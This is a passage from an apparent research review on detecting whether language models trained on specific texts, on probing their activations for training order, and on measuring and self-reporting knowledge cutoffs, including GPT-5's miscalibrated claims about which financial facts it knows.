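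The researchers then applied the test to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with undisclosed training data. They set a threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 new books from 2023, which the test separated with an AUC of 0.88. They applied that threshold to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in a collection called Books3. For nearly 90% of the books, the test marked more than half of the excerpts as training data. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but the threshold came from comparing famous older books with new ones, so a test that responded to a book's age or fame would also have marked many of the excerpts.

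In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) avoided uncertainty about the training data by training 19 existing models, with up to 13 billion weights, on sentences chosen for the study. Each model trained on 600 sentences, one to three times, from blog posts too recent to have been in its original data. The recognition test paired each studied sentence with one the model had not trained on, and counted the model as correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss.

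After one exposure, nearly all the models scored very highly, even when the other sentence differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Orhan estimated that they did better than people had in a similar 1967 experiment. A single exposure to strings of random words even made those strings more probable than ordinary English sentences the model had not studied.

Recall was harder. The models had to complete a sentence from its first half. After one exposure they were far from perfect, but after three most of them made almost no errors. Orhan then kept training one model on news articles to see how long the memories lasted. Recall fell sharply within about ten updates and then declined slowly, though the model could still recall some sentences after 100,000 updates. Recognition declined much less.

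These results show that a single exposure can leave a trace, but the conditions were nearly ideal. Orhan chose the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory scores and, for the recognition results, tested the models right after training them on the sentences. Ordinary pretraining has neither advantage. "Recognition" is also a generous word here, because a program compares two losses and the model itself never identifies a sentence as one it knows.

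### The same tests under fair controls

The experiments with books and Wikipedia pages compared older texts with newer ones, and later work often kept this design. For example, *As If We've Met Before* (2025) tests its method for recognizing books partly on 100 titles published after January 2023. Old and new texts differ in subject and style, so a test can separate them without detecting anything about training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which classifiers with no access to the language model beat the best published tests on several collections of this kind.

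A fairer comparison needs a model whose training data are public, such as OLMo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used it to build a benchmark of nine kinds of text, from web pages to mathematics problems. They matched texts from the training data with texts from outside it on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could measure these. They also checked that the outside texts shared few 13-token stretches with the training data. Finally, they trained a classifier only on which words each text contained, without using the language model. Its AUC was 0.50, the chance level expected if the two groups are well matched.

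Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 18 detection methods on four sizes of OLMo 2. The best reached an AUC of 0.68. One of the best, also one of the oldest, compares a text's probability under the model with how well an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. Two methods prompt the model instead of reading its probabilities, one of them with a multiple-choice quiz much like DE-COP's quiz for books. Both averaged an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. They did not test DE-COP itself, so the result is stronger evidence against the general approach than against that method.

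Banaei and colleagues controlled the training themselves. They started from the released copy of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, saved after pretraining, and reran its official midtraining on 50 billion tokens in the original order. The only planned change was to replace about 0.2% of the data with their own documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include. The Allen Institute had already released the model from the original run, so the researchers could compare two nearly identical models. Their main results come from 4,832 pairs whose documents had not been in the earlier training data and whose chosen document was included only once.

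The table shows how Min-K% Prob did in four studies that chose their texts in different ways.

| Study | Texts in the training data | Texts outside it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2023) | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Wikipedia pages on events from 2023 on | 0.72 |
| Duarte and colleagues | Suspect books from 2021 or earlier | Books from 2023 on | 0.84 |
| Shi and colleagues (2026) | Matched texts of nine kinds | Texts matched on vocabulary, date and quality | 0.66 |
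| Banaei and colleagues | One document of each pair, by coin flip | The other document of the pair | 0.53 |

The studies used different models and texts, so the controls don't explain all of the drop. Documents are hard to detect when a model with 1 billion weights has processed them once. Collections of school mathematics problems, on which the better methods reached AUCs of about 0.9, also raise the benchmark's averages. But the choice of texts matters a great deal. When Shi and colleagues (2026) picked the training texts at random instead of matching them, the AUCs of individual methods moved by up to 0.42, sometimes downward. When Nik Khah kept the same famous sentences from the training data and changed only the sentences they were compared with, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94.

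Training passages are somewhat easier to recognize with larger models. On the matched benchmark, the average AUC rose from 0.56 for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.61 for the largest, with 32 billion weights, and most of the gain came by 13 billion. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known methods, which trains many extra models for comparison. It worked on models with up to 1 billion weights, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody outside the companies can run the same checks on them without their training data.

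Even one exposure leaves a trace. Banaei and colleagues found that adding a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% more than the probability of its twin's tokens. The added document gained more in 85% of pairs, and comparing it with its twin raised the AUC to 0.77. But the effect varied so much between documents that it could rarely show whether a particular one had been in the training data. With a single threshold for all documents, set to wrongly flag 1% of texts outside the training data, the test caught only 3.8% of those inside. With a separate threshold for short question-and-answer posts, it caught about half of them. Evidence also adds up across documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a whole collection, so a publisher with a large back catalog has better prospects than the author of one essay.

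Repetition strengthens the trace, but how easily it can be detected depends on the method. Banaei and colleagues added some scientific papers to the training data up to 32 times and found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At eight copies, they could detect 79% of the papers with a 1% false alarm rate, although each group had only about 100 pairs. Nik Khah compared the losses of different sentences, without twins. That test did about equally well on sentences with one copy in the training data and sentences with several hundred, with an AUC of 0.60 overall. The AUC reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. The two results are compatible because the trace grows with each copy, but without a twin it is lost among the much larger differences in how predictable sentences are.

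### When completion gives the wrong answer

Extracting a passage from a model seems to be better evidence that the passage was in its training data than the probability the model assigns to it, since a model is unlikely to produce a long, unusual passage by luck. Extraction can still wrongly suggest that a passage was in the training data, or that it wasn't.

A model may have memorized a text that it doesn't reproduce. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024) followed two open models, Pythia with 1 billion weights and Amber with 7 billion, through part of their pretraining. At each saved checkpoint, the researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a sequence, let it generate the next 64, and counted the changes needed to turn its output into the real text. They focused on sequences the model had processed only once.

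Some sequences needed more than 50 changes at one checkpoint and fewer than 10 at a later one, although the model had apparently not processed them again in between. The researchers suspected that the text was already in the weights and that later training had only happened to make it easier to retrieve. To test this, they added a small amount of random noise to every weight of the earlier checkpoint, did this 200 times, and kept the version that came closest to the real text. This recovered many of the sequences that would surface later, but not sequences that never surfaced or that the model had not yet processed. Picking the best of 200 attempts therefore doesn't explain the result.

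The researchers call this latent memorization. The hidden sequences had a much lower loss than sequences the model had not memorized, so a test based on probability can find text that a completion test misses. Similarly, a model could no longer state some facts, but their wording remained more probable than before training.

The evidence that the model trained on these sequences only once is incomplete. The search for repeated copies covered only the stretch of training under study, and one of the paper's examples is a Creative Commons license notice, whose wording appears all over the internet. The model may well have trained on it earlier. These sequences are also a minority. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average document's effect faded considerably. Documents added during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

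A model may also complete a text that was never in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half the models could produce word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences.

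In most of these cases, the training data still contained near-copies with a word changed or shorter fragments of the same sequence, or the sequence was predictable enough for a model to work out, such as a list of numbers that counts upward. When the researchers also removed text that partly overlapped with the sequences, the share fell to about 1%. In a similar experiment on OLMo 2, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the sequences the model could complete were often software licenses and other boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions.

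Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They fine-tuned models until they completed a chosen passage, such as a blog post from that day, using data in which no document shared a stretch of text with it longer than a set limit. One of their methods trained the model on many shorter fragments of the passage. Building such data requires the whole passage, so its content did reach the model, even though no training document contained all of it.

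When a model completes a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is still good evidence that it trained on that wording somewhere. It is much weaker evidence of which document the wording came from, and an author who claims that a company copied her book usually needs to know the source.

### Familiarity without an occasion

When these tests detect something, it resembles what psychologists call familiarity, the sense of having encountered something before without remembering the encounter. Orhan explicitly uses loss as a stand-in for familiarity. Training on a document can make its tokens slightly more probable, but this change contains no information about the occasion, much as a person with source amnesia remembers a fact but not how they learned it.

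Familiarity of this kind can also come from related texts. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, most of the added text came from scientific papers. Papers from the same website that the researchers had not added also became more probable, by 0.042 on the logarithmic scale. Papers they had added gained only 0.023 more than that. A rise in a paper's probability therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model was trained on that paper or only on related ones.

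This also limits what a model could report about itself. Comparing the model with a twin that had not trained on the added documents gave an AUC of 0.77, but a model answering a question can't make that comparison. The studied model's average probabilities alone gave an AUC of 0.52. So even a model that could read its own probabilities perfectly and report them honestly would do little better than chance at recognizing a document it had processed once. Its activations might hold more information than its probabilities do, a possibility that matters for experiments on the order of training.

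A model would be better at recognizing text as widely copied as the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, but it could also guess that such a famous novel was in its training data without relying on any memory of the passage.

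## Telling earlier training from later training

To test whether a model's activations show when it learned something, researchers need a model whose training order they know. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) made one by fine-tuning a small model in six stages.

### Six groups of invented names

They began with Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about 1 billion weights, and a database of 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string, such as "sjdhf" for Cleopatra, so that nothing the model had learned about these people in pretraining could affect the results. Each fine-tuning example was a short question with its answer, such as "When was sjdhf born?" and "1st century BC". The model trained on four questions about each person, on topics such as birth, death, occupation and nationality.

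The researchers divided the people into six groups of about 2,700. They fine-tuned the model on each group's questions in turn, for five epochs (full passes through the data) per group. Afterwards they asked the model a kind of question it had not trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations. These are the lists of numbers that each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 successive layers produces for every token. All the invented names were three tokens long, so the researchers could compare the same layer and token position across names.

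Six groups of random strings should differ only in when the model trained on them, whereas old and new novels also differ in other ways. The researchers checked this by trying to tell the groups apart in the original model, before any fine-tuning, and in a model that had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start. They did no better than chance in either model.

### Six averages in order

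For each group, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer and token position over all the group's names. They then subtracted the first group's average from the last group's. The result, d, is a direction that shows how each number changes between the earliest group and the latest. Projecting any other average, a, onto this direction turns it into a single number:

position = (a · d) / |d|

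Here a · d means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |d| is the length of d. Suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers, and that three of the groups had these averages:

| Group | Average activation | Position along d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (3, 2.5) | 3.8 |
| 6 | (5, 5) | 7.0 |

In this example, d is (3, 4) and has length 5. Groups 1 and 6 must end up apart because they define the direction, but group 3 could have fallen anywhere.

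In the real model, all six averages fell in the order of training, almost on a straight line. A random ordering of the four middle groups would match the training order only one time in 24. The result held in four separate runs, each with its own names. Two of them used phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" instead of random strings, and more varied sentences. The direction, computed from only two of the runs, put the groups in order in all four. Directions between most other pairs of groups also worked, even the one from the fifth group to the sixth. The exceptions were directions between neighboring early groups, which put a few of the averages in the wrong order.

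The lines from the four runs were also roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, because they would expect separate fine-tuning runs to create different directions. But all the runs started from the same weights, so fine-tuning may have changed those weights in similar ways each time.

In another projection, the six averages form a slight curve instead of a straight line, and the plane that fits them best captures only about 1% of the variation in the activations. The groups also overlap heavily, so the averages alone don't show whether anyone could tell which group a particular name came from.

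### Reading the stage from a single name

To find out, the researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that multiply each number in the activations by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability. If the sum for a name is 1.5, the probe assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, that the name came from the later of two groups. Training the probe means choosing the weights that best separate the two groups.

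A probe could succeed by learning which individual names belong to which group, so the researchers trained each probe on 80% of the names and tested it on the other 20%. The language model itself had trained on all of the names.

Probes separated names in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about 80% for names made of ordinary words. Groups closer together in training were harder to separate, and the fifth and sixth groups were easier to tell apart than the first and second. The probes worked best on activations from the second half of the model's layers, at the end of the name or the end of the question.

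A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model can use it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), researchers trained small models on tasks such as addition and multiplication, and probes could extract the right answers from the activations at checkpoints where the models could not yet produce them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues from tests on other pretrained models that high probe accuracy does not establish that a model encodes a property linearly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have evidence beyond probe accuracy, because the averages line up and probes from separate runs point in similar directions.

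To test whether a model could use information about training order, researchers took one that had trained on two groups of aliases in sequence and fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. The fine-tuning included the correct answers for 80% of the aliases, and the model was right 79.8% of the time on the rest.

This is a self-report that depends on a trace of training, since no text the model had trained on gave the stage of the remaining names. But the researchers had to teach the model with thousands of correct answers, and the task doesn't require any notion of earlier or later. The model only has to learn which letter goes with which kind of activation, much as a probe does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model can use the signal without such training. They also ask whether a model could use it to spot beliefs that developers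 had recently edited into it, but they did not test this.

### What the direction measures

The researchers call the signal "training-order recency", though their tests show this description is only approximate. At each checkpoint during training, the group the model had just trained on was at one end of the line, and groups it had not yet trained on were at the other. Earlier research had found that probes can separate names a model has seen in training from names it has not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed a direction from unseen groups to a group the model had trained on, and this direction also put the six groups in training order. Both signals may therefore be a single measure of familiarity, strongest for recent names and weakest for unseen ones.

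The direction does not measure the time since the model first trained on a group. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the six groups, as a seventh stage, that group moved to the most recent end. Sometimes the groups that had followed it in the original training moved with it, and their order reversed. So a group's position can change because of later training on other groups.

The amount of training also matters. When the researchers trained on one group for 15 epochs instead of five, its average moved further toward the recent end. They expect that a large enough difference could reverse the order, for example if the model trained on one group for 30 epochs and then on another for three. A probe could then label the first group as the more recent one. But the effect doesn't require repeated text. In another experiment, the model trained once on 20 different examples about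 each person, and the probes worked as well as they had after five passes through four examples.

After the six stages, the researchers trained the model for another 30 epochs on all the groups shuffled together, so that every group was equally recent. The groups' averages along the direction moved closer together but stayed in the original order. This is the hardest result to explain, because the groups should have merged if the direction measured only recency. Probe accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell from above 90% to about 63%, and from about 80% to about 60% with names made of ordinary words. The researchers trained new probes at every checkpoint, so outdated probes don't explain the decline.

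They suggest that training may leave the old difference in place because removing it would not reduce the loss. They also consider whether the direction tracks the average time since all of a group's exposures. That doesn't fit well either, because most of the decline in accuracy came in the first few epochs of mixed training, and accuracy then stayed mostly flat.

The activations seem to carry a rough measure of how recently the model trained on a name, but very little information about when it trained on a particular sentence. In a separate experiment, the researchers included every person in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. For example, the model might train on the birth of "sjdhf" in the first stage and on their occupation in the second. Probes identified which stage had contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed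 this signal completely.

### Activation size and confidence

Recent training might leave larger activations or make the model more confident, and a probe could pick up either difference. In a model trained on two groups, the activations at the last token were longer on average for the later group (16.1 versus 15.4). But at an earlier token the average length was the same for both groups, and probes there were still right about 70% of the time.

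The researchers then controlled for six statistics of each name's activations at once, including their length, largest value and spread. They sorted the names into bins with similar combinations of these statistics and discarded names until each bin held equal numbers from the two groups, so a probe trained on the remaining names could gain little from the statistics. Because training on fewer names makes any probe less accurate, they compared this probe with one trained on a random sample of the same size. The two were about equally accurate at most of the last ten token positions.

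Balancing seven statistics of the model's predictions, including how uncertain they were, also made a difference at only two of those positions, but the difference was larger. The researchers then had the model continue each question 20 times and balanced the names on how uncertain and varied the continuations were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but most of the signal remained.

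A short post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, proposes the related explanation that probes for training order might be detecting good predictions, if a model predicts recently learned names better. The post used Llama-3.2-1B's activations at each token to estimate the score the model had given that token when predicting it. In most of the later layers, a linear formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these scores.

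The controls provide some evidence against this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the two groups on the probabilities the model had given to earlier tokens, which had almost no effect at most positions. But they balanced each set of statistics separately, so several weak signs of confidence could together explain part of the result. They say they don't know what produces the signal.

### Order in pretraining

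The same team found the signal in three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the Llama model using a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. Probes on that model separated the first and last groups about 85% of the time. All of these models are small, and the team trained them on artificial data in clearly separate stages at a constant learning rate, whereas ordinary pretraining shuffles documents and lowers the learning rate over time.

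Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the direction they found could reveal the order of pretraining data. They considered that pretraining might have created the direction because documents on one topic can arrive close together, which makes it useful for the model to draw on what it learned most recently. But shuffling separates related documents, which makes this explanation less plausible.

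Other researchers have found traces of pretraining order in token probabilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test to help a company prove that someone else's model derives from its own. The test takes passages from the company's training data and computes the rank correlation between their order in training and the probabilities the suspect model gives them. Because the company shuffled its data, an unrelated model should show no correlation, while a derived model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to later passages.

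The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Suppose someone picks two passages at random and guesses that the more probable one came later in training. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the guess would be right about 53% of the time at a correlation of 0.1, and barely more than half the time at 0.001. With up to a million passages, though, even these small correlations can be clear evidence. The test indicated that one widely used Pythia model had trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation described. It also detected the order of a model's first pass through its data after the model had made a second pass in a different order. Similarly, the order of the six groups was still detectable after mixed training.

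Traces of training order are easier to see in averages. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), a co-author's account of the work, describes a model after 80,000 updates. Its loss was lowest on text from around update 75,000, followed by text from updates 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. A model trained on the data in a different order showed no such pattern. The original Pythia researchers had found no link between training order and which sequences their models memorized. Potts thinks this was because they counted only exact reproductions, which hid smaller differences in probability.

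A finished model's loss can be lower on text from earlier in training than on text from the end. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) tested finished models on their own training data, batch by batch. In one experiment, they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model had its lowest loss on data from before the cut, so ordering the batches by loss, with the lowest loss last, would have placed the final ones too early.

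In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the effects of early documents faded, but documents added late had only a slightly larger effect on average at the end of the run. The model had processed the late documents at a lower learning rate, which roughly cancelled their advantage. The researchers warn that a different learning-rate schedule could give a different result. In *Hubble* (2025), models that trained on inserted texts only early in pretraining did worse on memorization tests than models that trained on them late.

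These studies show that pretraining can leave some information in the weights about the order of the training texts, but the researchers found it only by comparing many texts and checking them against the training records.

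## Stating the knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its information ends, and one model can have several. The stated cutoff is the date its developer publishes, if any. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when a user asks, which may be different. The measured cutoff comes from tests of what the model knows about each period.

OpenAI's stated cutoff is 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). *The Knowledge Cutoff Is a UX Surface, Not a Footnote* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives August 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2025 for Google's Gemini 3. Both sources are blogs that repeat the developers' dates. According to the June list, Anthropic distinguishes the cutoff of a model's training data from the cutoff of its reliable knowledge.

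*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that a model knows nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, while fine-tuning examples collected afterwards contain some newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no date for some or all of their models.

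The delay between cutoff and release also varies. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about three months after its stated cutoff and GPT-5.1 more than thirteen months after its own. Even a model that knew its release date and subtracted a typical delay could misjudge its cutoff by several months.

### Dated versions of a page

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early way to measure a cutoff without asking the model questions. It collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions were most predictable to a model. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. If a model gives every token on a page a probability of 0.10, its average loss is 2.3 and its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

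A model trained on the March 2020 version of the page about Liverpool should predict that wording better than the wording from 2017 or 2023, which would show up as lower perplexity. A single page gives a noisy estimate, so for each month the researchers dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest across all the pages. They called the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

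The method gave the expected answer for models trained only on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from around March 2020. But RedPajama, an open model whose training data include a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, had its lowest perplexity on text from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web. A snapshot taken in 2023 still contains a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model's perplexity was still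 lowest on versions of Wikipedia pages from around January 2020.

Perplexity identifies the version of a page that a model predicts best, which can be years older than the newest version it trained on. This is useful to someone who relies on a model for tax rules that change every year, but it is a poor guide to when the training data end. Measuring perplexity also requires token probabilities, which outsiders often can't obtain for commercial models.

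### Questions about dated events

A researcher can also ask about events in order of date and see where the answers start to fail. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers people could not reliably have predicted, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. They told each model they tested to answer briefly or write "I don't know", and a second language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer.

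An algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. It cuts the series of scores into stretches so that the scores within each stretch lie close to their average, with a penalty for each cut to prevent too many. It can find more than one such date for a model.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
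| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (0324 version) | none | Sep 2023 | Jul 2024 |

The full table covers 35 models, and developers had published a cutoff date for 23 of them. Six of the 23 gave the same month as their developer, and the other 17 all gave an earlier one. Grok 4, from xAI, was about a year too early (the paper gives its answer as October 2023 in one place and November 2023 in another). GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, was nearly three years too early. Its answers didn't fit that date either, since it declined only 5.9% of the questions about events before September 2023, although most of them concerned events after the cutoff it gave.

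The measured dates can also be too early, because a refusal earns no credit. If a developer has trained a model to decline questions about recent events, the model will show a break where it starts to decline, even if it knows about later events. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its last break, so it is hard to tell from the test whether it lacked knowledge of those events or habitually refused.

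Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two breaks may have been trained on older data in one stage and newer data in another. This probably doesn't explain the earlier breaks, because 14 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage with data from the same month. The questions may have become harder around then, or the web text that all these companies use may contain less about the following period.

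A single date can also hide large differences in what a model knows about different subjects. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about events in 22 countries and the wider world. Accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, roughly in line with the stated cutoffs. Even for events before 2023, which every model's training data covered, accuracy for some countries was up to 40 percentage points lower than for the United States.

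### Where a model's own date comes from

A model's simplest source for its knowledge cutoff is a date in the developer's instructions. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting, in line with its stated cutoff of October 2023. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered that they had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The researchers caution that it may have guessed, since press reports in October had already discussed a possible visit. Even so, the date in the instructions changed which questions the model would answer.

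van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested the possible sources one at a time. They asked models for the current year, which is not the same as the cutoff, but a model without a date in its instructions often answers as if the present were the end of its data. Most of their experiments used OLMo 2, whose training data run to the end of 2023.

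The first experiment used instructions containing a sentence such as "The current year is 2058", with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 with ordinary fine-tuning gave the year in the instructions 51% of the time. A version whose fine-tuning examples had included a year in the instructions did so 95% of the time. The model can read the date in its context window, but it needs some training to rely on it.

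Fine-tuning can also supply the date. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the smallest OLMo 2 model on the same examples with every year shifted by a fixed number. When they added 200 to every year, the model answered 2223 instead of 2023. The shifted examples contained dates in many contexts, so a developer may influence a model's answer without writing any examples about the current year.

Without either source, a model would have to guess its cutoff, for instance from how much it knows about each period, and the guess would probably be too early. People go on writing about a year long after it ends. If a developer collects text in December 2023, the web holds more than a decade of writing about 2010 but only a few weeks of writing about November 2023. The last months before a cutoff therefore look thinly covered, even when the data include everything published about them so far.

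The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2010" in samples of OLMo 2's pretraining data. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, more than a decade before the data ended. The old web pages that Cheng and colleagues found in newer snapshots would add to the imbalance.

Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models gave early dates, with average answers ranging from 2011 to 2016 depending on the size of the model and the stage of pretraining. They gave the chosen year a probability of only about 5%. This doesn't prove that they judged by how much they knew, because a pretrained model continues documents, and the documents it learned from treat many different years as the current one.

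A test of recurring events had a similar result. The researchers asked for the most recent instance of 18 events, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models gave an answer that was correct as of the end of their data only 4% of the time, and 81% of the time they named a real but older instance. In another experiment, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which removed the years. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, two years too early, so pretraining seems to provide a rough date that fine-tuning then corrects.

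Text about other chatbots may explain some of the other early dates. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI published for GPT-3.5, a much older model. The web contains many conversations with that model, and GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from them. Pęzik and colleagues consider other explanations, including fine-tuning that made the model cautious about what it claims to know.

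Pretraining leaves a better trace of the data's end date in the model's grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was", and after "In 2040 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the first year at which present and future forms became more probable than past ones. Across 13 pretrained models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Estimating the same date from perplexity on Wikipedia pages gave an average error of 2.7 years.

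The smallest OLMo 2 model changed tense at 2023, when its data ended. When asked directly for that date before fine-tuning, it gave years that averaged 2011. Its weights therefore held good information about the date, but its direct answers didn't reflect it. Similarly, a model reported the training-order signal only after the researchers had trained it on correct answers.

After fine-tuning, the direct answer was also 2023, so it seemed to agree with the verb tense. But putting a different year in the instructions changed the direct answer 95% of the time and brought the verb tense to the requested year only 1.7% of the time. Larger models from other families varied, though even the most responsive changed tense correctly for only about half of the years. Editing the weights could change either the direct answer or the tense, but left the other nearly unchanged. A model's correct answer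 about the current year may therefore come from its fine-tuning examples, even when its weights hold separate evidence for the same date.

### Claims about single facts

A model can also state its cutoff indirectly, by saying which facts it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this because of a problem in finance. An investor can check whether a model can forecast inflation by running a backtest, in which the model forecasts past figures and the investor compares its answers with what happened. This is quicker than waiting for next year's figures, but it only works if the model doesn't already know the past ones. Researchers try to guard against such prior knowledge by relying on the stated cutoff, asking the model what it knows, or instructing it to answer as of an earlier date. The paper tested all three safeguards.

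The FinDendro benchmark contains 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, including monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, the month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve decisions to raise, lower or hold interest rates. When asked about inflation in June 2023, for example, the model first chooses among 3.0% (the correct answer), 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.

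A separate prompt asks for the same value but offers eight options. Each of the four values appears once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess after "I do not know this value". The researchers grouped the facts by whether the model claimed to know the value, then scored each group using the model's answers to the first prompt.

A model can sometimes answer correctly without knowing anything about the month in question, because many figures barely change from month to month. Suppose a mortgage rate was 6.81% last month and the options for this month are 6.4%, 6.6%, 6.8% and 7.0%. A model that picks the option nearest to last month's rate will be right if the rate is now 6.8% but wrong if it is 7.0%. Qian and colleagues counted only the facts for which this strategy fails, which removed 47% of the numerical questions and left 1,007.

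The interest-rate decisions needed a different control, because "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months. The researchers calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months and averaged the three results, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third. With all 333 decisions included, the test has 1,340 controlled facts, and guessing would get about 27% of them right.

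GPT-5 was right on 76% of the controlled facts but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. The paper's other results imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, so the gap is smaller, but still large, when both percentages cover the same facts. It was right on 95% of the controlled facts it claimed to know and on 61% of those it said it did not know.

A researcher might try to clean a backtest by keeping only the facts that the model labels as unknown to it. GPT-5's measured cutoff on these questions was the third quarter of 2024, and 1,109 of the controlled facts fall before that point. GPT-5 labeled 46% of these as unknown, so the filter would keep about 510. GPT-5 answered about 380 of those (75%) correctly, while guessing would have produced about 140 correct answers.

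Facts from after the cutoff provide a fairer baseline. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 of them and still got 33% right, probably because it could rule out some options or extend a trend. If it did equally well on the earlier facts it didn't know, then it must have known about 63% of the earlier facts it disclaimed, or 320 out of 510. Most of the sample that the filter kept as clean would then be contaminated.

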